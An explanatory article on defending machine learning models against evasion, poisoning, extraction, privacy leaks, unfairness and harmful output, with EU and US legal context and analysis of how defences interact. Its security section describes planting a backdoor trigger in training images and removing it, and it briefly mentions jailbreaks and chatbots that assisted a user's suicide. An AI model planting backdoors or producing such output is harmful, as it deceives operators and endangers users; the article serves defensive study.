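# Protecting one machine learning model against several risks at once: security, privacy, fairness, transparency and safety

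## What can go wrong with a deployed model, and what defences exist?

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples, instead of following hand-written rules, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. Hospitals use such models to help read scans, banks use them to score loan applications, and employers use them to sort job applicants. A model that is usually right can still do harm in these settings. An attacker may trick it or copy it. It may leak the records it was trained on, treat one group of people worse than another, reach decisions that nobody can explain, or produce harmful text. Researchers have developed defences against each of these risks, mostly one risk at a time, and most of the defences make the model somewhat less accurate.

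A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Small models have thousands of them and large models have billions. Training sets these parameters. The training program runs an example through the model and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which to nudge every parameter so that the loss shrinks, takes a small step that way, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Inference means using the trained model on new inputs. A model can do well on its training examples just by fitting their quirks, so developers hold some examples back and report test accuracy, the share of these unseen examples that the model gets right.

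A defence can act at three stages of this pipeline. Before training, it changes the data. During training, it changes the loss or the way the parameters move. After training, it edits the finished model, filters what goes in or comes out, or merely reads something off the model. (Developers of language models use "pre-training" for the first and largest phase of training itself, which is not the same as the stage before training.)

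*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested eleven defences individually on the same two image tasks before combining any. FMNIST involves sorting small grey pictures of clothing into ten types, with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. UTKFace involves judging from a photograph of a face whether the person is under 30. Without any defence, the models averaged 91.0% accuracy on FMNIST and 80.3% on UTKFace over five runs. These are small laboratory tasks, and the same defences can reduce accuracy much more on harder problems.

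### Security: evasion, poisoning and extraction

An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A seller of counterfeit handbags might alter a listing photo too subtly for a shopper to notice, but enough that a marketplace's filter classifies the bag as a lamp. The attacker searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss.

The main defence, adversarial training, runs the same search during training and then trains the model on the results. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper, framed this as two nested problems, a maximisation inside a minimisation:

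$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|c\|\le r}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+c),\,y\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training set, with $|D|$ examples; $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label; $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$; $\ell$ is the loss; $c$ is the change to the input, $\|c\|$ its size, and $r$ the largest size the defender plans for. The inner part finds, for each example, the change within that limit that gives the highest loss. The outer part finds the parameters that keep the average of these losses low. A common setting for images is $r = 8/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255.

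On the clothing images, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 91% to 87% and raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 77%. Most developers who expect attacks would accept that trade-off. The results were worse on the face images, where ordinary accuracy fell by seven points to 73% and accuracy under attack rose from zero to only 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two classes.

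A loss of four to seven points is within the range found by *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Papers on robust models seldom report this comparison. The mean loss ran from 3.5 points, for ten classes of everyday objects and a fairly weak attack, to 17.5 points for a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons use a similar but not identical design; with exact matches only, the range is 4 to 14 points. The most robust model for the ten-class set, CIFAR-10, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly but only 75.3% of attacked ones. Standard adversarial training also provides no guarantee. Certified variants guarantee an upper bound on the loss, but only for changes within the chosen limit.

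Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds bad examples to the training data. The aim is either to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model give the answer the attacker chose. For example, a firm that gathers its training photos from the web cannot check each one, so a rival could post photos with a small white square in one corner and a false label. When Duddu, Zhang and Asokan did much the same to a tenth of the clothing images, the trigger worked on 99.95% of test pictures.

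The standard remedy is outlier removal. Poisoned records tend to look unlike the rest, so the developer finds them, deletes them and trains the model again. This loses some accuracy, because honest but unusual records are useful too. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan left this remedy out because earlier work had found that it was not robust. They tried a short extra round of training on clean data instead. On the clothing dataset, this reduced the trigger's success rate to 9.9% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so a trigger with no effect would score about the same, which means the backdoor was gone. On the face dataset, the success rate still averaged 57% and varied widely between runs. Pruning, which deletes the parameters that seem to serve the trigger, left a 66% success rate on the clothing dataset and lowered accuracy by 15 points on the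 face dataset.

In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending a paid service many inputs, recording the answers, and training a copy on them. A start-up could rebuild a competitor's photo-tagging service this way for the price of the queries. The usual defences help the owner prove the copying afterwards but do not prevent it. A watermark is something the owner plants in the model, often a deliberate backdoor in which a few odd inputs get odd labels, which a copy tends to reproduce. A fingerprint is a trait that the owner reads from the finished model and looks for in a suspect one. Data owners can also add a data watermark to a dataset, which helps them identify a model trained on it without permission.

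The backdoor watermark lowered the clothing model's accuracy by less than one point, and the model gave the planted answer on 99.9% of marked images. A version that builds the mark into the loss during training lowered accuracy by ten points, so accuracy depends more on which watermark is used than on whether one is used. Fingerprints don't lower accuracy because they don't change the model.

### Privacy: what a model gives away about its data

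If a dating app trains a model on its users' profiles, an attacker can use membership inference to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. A match reveals that the person uses the app. The attack works because models tend to behave differently on records they have memorised. Attribute inference reveals a trait that someone has chosen not to disclose, such as race. Data reconstruction recovers whole records, or a typical record of some class. With a text or image generator, it can produce near-copies of confidential training material.

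In distribution inference, an attacker learns about the training dataset as a whole rather than any one person. For example, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of cooperating attackers, describe an attacker who can tell a model trained on data with a male-to-female ratio of 0.1 from one trained on data with a ratio of 0.9. This kind of information can be a trade secret, and exposing it can also do worse harm. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, an earlier survey of how defences affect other risks, point out that someone could use census data this way to find where minorities live.

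The main defence is differential privacy, a guarantee that one record barely changes what a training procedure produces. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

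$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

$\Pr$ is the probability over the procedure's random choices, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and $e$ is the constant 2.718.... $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners set below one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Ignoring $\delta$, with $\varepsilon = 1.36$ no result can be more than about 3.9 times as likely with a person's record as without it. With $\varepsilon = 8$, which researchers often use, the factor is nearly 3,000. That is a weak formal guarantee, although it bounds the worst case and real attacks may be far less successful.

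Abadi and colleagues also gave the usual way to train under this guarantee, DP-SGD. At each step, the program draws a random sample of records and computes a separate gradient for each. It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no single record can have a large effect on the update. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to that limit, divides by the sample size, and updates the parameters. A "privacy accountant" tracks how much of the privacy budget the steps have used. Limiting the gradients and adding noise protect the records, but they also reduce accuracy, because the model learns less from unusual examples and the noise makes every update less precise.

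On the clothing images, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by about four points, from 91.0% to 86.8%, at $\varepsilon = 1.36$. The loss is much larger on harder tasks. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reproduces figures from 2022 in which DP-SGD reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 56.4% at $\varepsilon = 1$. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, the best accuracy that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites at $\varepsilon = 8$ is 39.2%, compared with 82.6% for the median ordinary model on the leaderboard that Bunzel used.

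Training first on public images, which need no protection, can remove most of the accuracy loss caused by differential privacy. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$ for a model first trained on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 shows the same sort of everyday objects as ImageNet, and its images are not sensitive. On photographs of diabetic patients' retinas, the same approach scored 83.6 without privacy, 80.8 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 69.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Language models show a similar pattern. The developers of VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, detected no memorised training text in it, but they reported in 2025 that it was still less useful than models trained without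 privacy.

Differential privacy does not protect against every privacy attack. It limits what a model reveals about any one record, but distribution inference targets traits of the whole dataset, which remain when any one record is removed. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) know of no defence against distribution inference that has a theoretical guarantee. Papers disagree about attribute inference. Waheed and colleagues count DP-SGD as a protection against it, whereas Duddu, Szyller and Asokan credit DP-SGD only with reducing membership inference and reconstruction, and call formal attribute privacy for machine learning an open problem. The second view seems safer to plan on, since a model can reveal a person's trait through general patterns it would have learned without that person's record.

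### Fairness: unequal errors

A hiring tool can be accurate overall and still reject qualified older applicants more often than qualified younger ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) mentions recruitment tools that discriminated by age. The cause may be the training method or the training data, which can reflect past prejudice or contain few examples of some group.

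Group fairness asks for equality of some error or outcome rate across groups, and there are several rates to choose from. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. Equalised odds compares how often the model is right and wrong about each group, given the truth. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the equalised odds gap is

$$P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid S=0,\,Y=y)\ -\ P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid S=1,\,Y=y), \qquad \hat y,\,y\in\{0,1\}$$

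where $P$ is a probability, $S$ is the person's group, $Y$ is the true answer and $\hat Y$ the model's answer, while $y$ and $\hat y$ are the particular values (0 for no, 1 for yes) that one is comparing. The bar means "among people for whom". If a tool shortlists 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, the gap for $\hat y = y = 1$ is 20 points. Zero is perfect.

The formula yields four signed differences, two of which are the negatives of the other two. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan do not say how they combine these into one figure. A common convention is to take the largest absolute value.

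Developers can rebalance the data before training or adjust the decision threshold for each group afterwards. The method that worked in these experiments acts during training and adds a penalty to the loss when the groups' rates differ. On the face images, with sex as the group, it cut the gap from 28.1 to 10.9 points and lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy varied by one to two points between runs, so the size of the accuracy loss is less certain than the gain in fairness. The experiments also included a before-training and an after-training method, both designed for tables of data, but neither worked on images. Adversarial debiasing, another during-training approach, trains a second network to guess a person's group from the model's output, and trains the model to make those guesses fail.

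### Transparency: reasons for a decision

Someone whose loan application is refused will want to know why, and a regulator may too. Developers can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Where that is not practical, they add explanations to a finished model, and these are of three main kinds. An attribution scores how much each part of the input, such as income or postcode, influenced the answer. One way to get the scores is to fit a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to that case. An influence-based explanation identifies the training records that most affected the answer. A recourse-based, or counterfactual, explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have turned a refusal into an acceptance.

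None of these requires retraining, so the model's accuracy does not change. However, Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations added afterwards can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. The experiments with the clothing images cannot show whether the explanations were good, because Duddu, Zhang and Asokan had no baseline to compare them with and assumed that they were effective.

### Safety: harmful output

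The fifth family matters most for models that write or draw. Vidal and Ferry cite chatbots that assisted a user's suicide or encouraged delusions. The main defence is further training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Many developers add a moderation filter, a separate check that blocks harmful requests or replies. Test accuracy is a poor measure of the drawbacks of these defences. A filter does not change the model's parameters, and its drawback is mostly that it also blocks some harmless requests.

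"Safety" and "security" have no settled meanings. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. By that definition, biased decisions are a safety problem and membership inference is a security problem. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" more broadly, to include malicious use. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) ties safety to the consequences of failures and security to the protection of particular components. The network company's *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts accountability under security, which few others do.

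From here on, security means resistance to evasion, poisoning and extraction, and safety means avoiding harmful output, whether or not anyone intended it. Privacy and fairness are separate categories. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, is both a security and a safety problem, because Duddu, He and colleagues class it as evasion and the resulting output is a safety failure.

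## Why must one model meet several requirements at once?

A deployed model affects several groups of people, and each group can reasonably expect something different from it. In a typical case, with invented numbers, a bank trains a model on half a million past loans. The model uses a new applicant's income, debts, payment history and address to estimate the chance that the person will fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above 5%.

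A loan applicant wants an accurate decision, error rates that do not depend on sex or ethnicity, and a reason if the bank refuses. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm refused them cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. Past borrowers have a claim to privacy, even if they never apply again, because their incomes and missed payments are in the training data. The bank wants to stop competitors from copying its expensive model and applicants from tricking it into approving bad loans, and regulators want evidence on all of these points.

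The possible attackers are just as varied. In *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan follows the pipeline from the owners of the data to the customers who use the finished model, and asks where the attacker is and what the target is at each point. In the bank's case, a broker who supplies records of old loans could tamper with them to corrupt the model (poisoning). An applicant could adjust the details on the form until the model approves the loan (evasion). A rival could send thousands of made-up applications through a price-comparison site and train a copy of the model on the answers (extraction). Someone at the firm that hosts the model could try to work out whether a past borrower's record was in the training data (membership inference).

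The bank cannot make up for dropping one requirement by meeting another. A watermark does not help an applicant who was refused because of her postcode, and neither does a clear explanation help a borrower whose missed payments have leaked. Some of the requirements also depend on each other. An attacker who can poison the data can make a fair model unfair, and a rival who copies the model may get some of the records it has memorised.

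Some of this protection can come from controls outside training. Checking payslips probably stops more false applications than adversarial training would, and limiting queries slows down copying of the model. But these controls don't correct unequal errors, and they make memorised records harder to reach without removing them.

The bank cannot simply add defences one at a time, because they can affect one another. Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, warn that the best protection against one concern may interfere with protection against another. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary from a research group that includes Asokan, adds that a defence can change a risk it was not meant to address, and that attackers can help each other.

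### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of these requirements on the same system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Annex III, the Act's main list of such uses, includes scoring people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

Five articles matter most for the bank. *Article 9* of the amended text, published by the European Commission, requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider, the company that develops the system, must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

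*Article 10* requires training data that represent the people the system will be used on. The provider must also look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under *Article 13*, the provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, how accurate, robust and secure it is and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand, overrule and stop the system. *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it has to meet all of these requirements.

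Lawmakers expected these requirements to affect one another. The fourth paragraph of *Article 9* requires providers choosing measures against a risk to consider the "possible interaction" between requirements that apply together, so that they reduce risk more effectively while striking an appropriate balance. If the bank uses adversarial training to satisfy Article 15, it should measure more than resistance to attack, because the training may also have lowered accuracy or widened the gap between groups. The fifth paragraph supports this reading, since the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

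Article 9 requires a provider to consider interactions between requirements, but it gives no method for finding them, no measure of an appropriate balance and no order of priority. Technical standards could supply some of this, but they are late. This duty also covers only the requirements in its own section of the Act, where the privacy of training data comes up mostly indirectly, through attacks on confidentiality and risks to fundamental rights. A conflict between a fairness method and a borrower's privacy therefore falls largely under data protection law.

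None of the five articles applies to the bank yet. The duties for credit scoring and the other Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review), have until 2 August 2028.

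If a system is already on the market or in use when the duties begin, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The bank could therefore launch a model in 2027 and run it for years outside these rules, although it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

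The current rule on using sensitive data to detect bias is already in force. To find out whether its model treats ethnic groups unequally, a bank needs to know people's ethnicity. That is one of the "special categories" of data, along with health and political opinions, that EU privacy law mostly forbids companies to use. Article 4a, which the European Union's Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows an exception where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions are demanding:

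- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company keeps a record of that access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
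- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data at all.

The earlier rule, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test. The final text keeps it. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can compare men with women, or old with young, without relying on Article 4a.

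The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. It requires the bank to have a lawful reason for using borrowers' records, to use no more of them than it needs, and to keep them secure. If a computer rejects an application without human involvement, the applicant can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, judged that opinion had moved towards recognising such a right, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed the right in February 2025 in a case about an Austrian credit check.

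Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right extends to partly automated decisions, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect before December 2027.

### What US law requires

American lenders have different duties, which changed in 2026. The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), bars discrimination against credit applicants and entitles those refused to the specific reasons. For decades, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, also covered disparate impact. Casey (2026), in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, defines this as harm from policies that look neutral but tend to hurt certain groups more. A model that never uses ethnicity but relies heavily on postcode could have this effect.

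In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop disparate-impact liability as far as they could. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from Regulation B, the bureau's rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new text states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) presents it as a clarification of what the law requires. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, notes that the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it.

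Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the rule's two other changes, which concern special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and discouraging people from applying. Neither changes the duty to give reasons for a refusal. A US bank must therefore still explain its refusals and avoid deliberate discrimination, but the CFPB no longer reads ECOA as forbidding unintended unequal outcomes.

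This may not last, because fair housing groups sued in May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, announced a second lawsuit in October. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the May lawsuit did not ask for a preliminary order to stop the rule taking effect.

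States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in federal court. They argue that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This matters when choosing a defence because many fairness methods use group membership. A bank that lends in both the EU and the US might need different fairness methods for otherwise identical models.

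### Three other deployments

Different requirements matter most in other settings, depending on the law, how severe the harm could be, and what attackers can access.

| Deployment | Requirements that bind together | Law | Severity of harm | Attackers' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Accuracy, privacy, fairness | Medical device rules and GDPR; AI Act duties from August 2028 | A missed tumour, or an exposed diagnosis | Usually narrow: staff and suppliers |
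| Face recognition in public places | Fairness, resistance to evasion, privacy | GDPR; AI Act duties from December 2027 | A wrongful stop or arrest | Wide: people control how they look to the camera |
| Public chatbot | Safety, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy | GDPR; AI Act transparency duties from August 2026 | Dangerous advice, or leaked personal details | Very wide: anyone can try any prompt, many times |

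A hospital has strong reasons to protect its patients' records, but a less accurate model can also injure patients. Strong differential privacy can reduce accuracy, as it did on the retina photographs described earlier. A hospital that keeps the model on its own computers may reasonably rely on access controls and accept a weaker formal privacy guarantee. This is no longer reasonable if the hospital later shares the model with other hospitals or sells it, because many more people could then attack it.

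The legal duties for imaging may also shrink. The European Union's Omnibus lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products whose own safety laws give at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

The legal duties for face recognition depend on the task. The list of high-risk systems in Statewatch's *Annex I* covers systems that identify people remotely, but not those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A camera that searches a crowd for suspects is therefore high-risk, while a gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo is not. *Article 14* requires two competent people to confirm a remote identification separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this rule for policing and border control, where a false match may do the most damage. Human checks reduce the harm from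 false matches, but reviewers see only the matches that the system proposes. They never see a person it missed because an altered face fooled it, so their checks do not replace a defence against evasion.

Most public chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, so fewer legal duties apply. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. For these chatbots, attackers' access matters more than the law, because a safeguard that fails once in ten thousand attempts will fail often if millions of people use the chatbot.

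One new rule connects safety to security. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose system that could foreseeably produce such images is legal only if it has adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this, and its developer must account for foreseeable misuse. A filter that users can defeat by rewording the request would therefore probably not be enough.

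### What companies do, and which risks come first

We have little direct evidence of how many companies defend one model against several risks. Szyller and Asokan base their argument on what deployment requires, and their experiments test defences rather than what companies do. Asokan also cites industry interviews published by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, which found that most of the organisations lacked the tools to protect their models against attack. The interviews covered only attacks, so they cannot show how many firms combine such protection with fairness or explanations.

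The plaintiffs in the May lawsuit over US lending rules include companies that help lenders detect, explain and reduce bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. National Mortgage News expects the new rule to affect firms that banks hire to check their compliance with fair-lending law. Lenders evidently pay for fairness checks, and legal duty seems to be a large part of the reason. Some buy this work from specialists, who may have no part in securing the model or protecting its data. That would make it easy to miss how fairness, security and privacy measures affect one another, though neither report examines this.

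A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that many attacks in research papers are rare in practice, so a company has little reason to defend against all of them. An applicant who wants to mislead a bank can lie about income, which is much easier than computing the smallest change that flips a model's decision. Many laboratory attacks also assume that the attacker can see the model's parameters or send unlimited queries. Asokan wants researchers to state what data the attacker has, how much of the model the attacker can see, how many queries the attacker can send, and whether the attacker breaks the rules or is merely curious.

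But the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they do not happen. An attacker can carry out membership inference with queries that look ordinary, so a company might never notice. Extraction is now also a concern outside the laboratory. Asokan's examples include OpenAI's public complaint in January 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had improperly copied ChatGPT.

This suggests that the bank should first address unequal errors and missing explanations, which need no attacker and can affect applicants every day, along with ordinary security for borrowers' records. Protection against copying matters more if outsiders can query the model freely, and membership inference matters more if the bank shares the model. Sophisticated evasion can probably wait until the bank has dealt with applicants who simply lie. The bank should still measure the lowest-priority risks, because a defence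 added for another reason could make one of them worse.

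## How can a defence against one risk change another?

Adversarial training tends to make membership inference easier, and differential privacy tends to make models less accurate for minority groups. Researchers had documented many such side effects one at a time before Duddu, Szyller and Asokan looked for common causes. In their survey, they proposed two, overfitting and memorisation. An effective defence increases, reduces or relies on at least one of them. Attacks tend to exploit them too, so a change that helps with one risk can increase or reduce another.

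### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. The survey measures this as the difference between two average losses:

$$G_{err}\ =\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim D_{te}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\ -\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim D_{tr}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_\theta$ is the model, $D_{tr}$ is the training data and $D_{te}$ is the unseen test data. In practice, the survey uses the gap in accuracy. If the bank's model is correct on 95% of its training loans and 85% of new ones, the gap is ten percentage points.

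Memorisation concerns one record at a time. It is the difference that a record's presence in the training data makes to the model's answer for that same record:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\ =\ \Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]\ -\ \Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S\setminus z_i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

$A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training data, and $z_i$ is the record with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. $S\setminus z_i$ is the same data without that record. The probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose the bank trains 100 models with one borrower's record and 100 without it. The borrower was well paid and had no debts, but defaulted. If 95 of the first hundred models correctly predict the default and only 15 of the second hundred do, the score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, and the models have largely memorised the record. The score is close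 to zero for a typical borrower, whom the models get right with or without that borrower's record.

Rare but genuine cases have few similar records for a model to learn from. The survey cites work showing that a model may need to memorise some of these cases to reach high accuracy.

Duddu and colleagues used a toy example to show that overfitting and memorisation can occur separately. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, to distinguish two classes of generated points. When the classes were well separated in both training and test data, neither problem appeared. They then added noise to the test points only, so that some crossed the boundary between the classes. The network still classified every training point correctly but got some test points wrong, which is overfitting. It had not memorised any training point, though, because it would have classified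 each one the same way after training on only its neighbours.

In the opposite case, only the training points had added noise, which pushed the two classes close together near the boundary. The network classified both these points and the clean test points correctly, so the gap between training and test accuracy was zero. But it classified some difficult training points correctly only because it had trained on them, so the memorisation score was high.

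The overfitting half of this example is a little artificial, because many practitioners would say that the noisy test points came from a different source and would not blame the network. But it satisfies the formula, and it shows that an average over a dataset cannot tell us what happened to a particular record. With realistic data and large networks, the two usually occur together, and the rest of the survey assumes that they do.

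### What influences them

The survey lists eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation.

| Group | Factor | Link to overfitting or memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Number of records | More records reduce overfitting |
| Training data | Length of the tail | More rare classes mean more memorised records |
| Training data | Number of attributes per record | More attributes mean less memorisation of each one |
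| Training data | Priority of stable attributes | Higher priority means better results on new data and less memorisation |
| Training objective | Smoothness of the loss | On a less smooth loss, the model treats hard records as special cases |
| Training objective | Distinguishability | Memorisation makes the model behave visibly differently in different cases |
| Training objective | Distance from the decision boundary | Memorised records tend to lie closer to the boundary |
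| Model | Capacity (number of parameters) | Larger models generally memorise more |

A dataset has a long tail when a few classes hold most of the records and many classes hold only a few each. A stable attribute keeps its predictive value when circumstances change, as the ratio of debt to income probably would. A spurious attribute loses it, as a postcode might if it predicted default only because a local factory closed the year the bank collected its data. The decision boundary is where the model's answer changes, so a record near it needs only a small change to get a different answer.

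Distinguishability concerns differences in what an attacker can observe, which is the model's answers and, with more access, its internal signals, gradients or parameters. The survey divides it into three types, because these observations may differ between datasets (including between records inside and outside the training data), between groups of people, or between models. Membership inference exploits the first type, and unfair treatment appears as the second. The third type matters to an owner looking for a stolen copy, who wants the copy to look like the original and other models to look different.

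Model capacity has a more complicated effect on overfitting than on memorisation. A model that is too small misses real patterns, so making it bigger can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Once the model is big enough to capture those patterns, adding capacity may leave the gap unchanged while memorisation keeps growing.

### From factors to a prediction

For seven defences and eight risks, the survey records which factors matter and in which direction, based on published studies. A developer can then predict a side effect in four steps:

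1. Find the factors that the defence and the risk share.
2. Compare the directions for each shared factor. If the defence and the risk both go up with the factor, or both go down, expect the risk to rise. If the directions are opposite, expect it to fall.
3. Weigh the results. If all the factors agree, that is the prediction. If not, follow the dominant factor, which takes expert knowledge to choose.
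4. Test the prediction by experiment, and check whether the other factors change the result.

In their conference slides, Duddu and colleagues call the three factors in the objective group "active", because attacks exploit them directly, and treat them as dominant. They call the data and model factors "passive", because these usually stay fixed while someone tests a defence.

Differential privacy and evasion, for example, share three factors: the tail, the smoothness of the loss and the distance from the boundary. A long tail makes differential privacy less effective and evasion more effective, so this factor suggests a lower risk of evasion. But DP-SGD also makes the loss less smooth and leaves training records closer to the boundary, and both changes help an attacker. Because these two factors are active, the predicted risk is higher, which is what most of the experiments in the survey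 found.

The directions in step 2, however, mix two kinds of relationship: the defence changes some factors and only benefits from others. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from most training records. It also works better with more records, but it does not add any to the dataset. A shared factor such as dataset size shows that conditions which suit the defence also hinder the attack, but this is not a side effect of the defence.

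Seven defences and eight risks make 56 pairs, including those that match a defence with the risk it targets. The survey found no studies of 14 pairs, five of which involve fingerprinting. The number of unstudied pairs is arguably 18, because there were also no direct studies of watermarking and the four privacy risks. Duddu and colleagues filled in those four entries with results on data poisoning, which works in a similar way to watermarking.

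### A hard case: adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. The directions below are those that Duddu and colleagues give.

| Shared factor | Adversarial training goes with | Membership inference goes with | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Length of the tail | Shorter | Longer | Lower |
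| Priority of stable attributes | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Distance from the boundary (active) | Greater | Smaller | Lower |
| Distinguishability of training records (active) | Greater | Greater | Higher |
| Capacity | Larger | Larger | Higher |

Counting the factors on each side gives the wrong prediction for adversarial training. Four factors point to a lower risk and two to a higher one, but studies by Song and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues, both cited in the survey, found that the risk rises. Adversarial training does not itself change the number of records, the tail or capacity, but even without these three factors, the count is two to one for a lower risk.

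According to the survey, adversarial training makes the model memorise altered versions of its training records. This increases the influence of some records on the model's behaviour, which makes training records easier to distinguish from others. The increase in distance describes most training records, but such an average can hide a minority that the model has fitted very closely.

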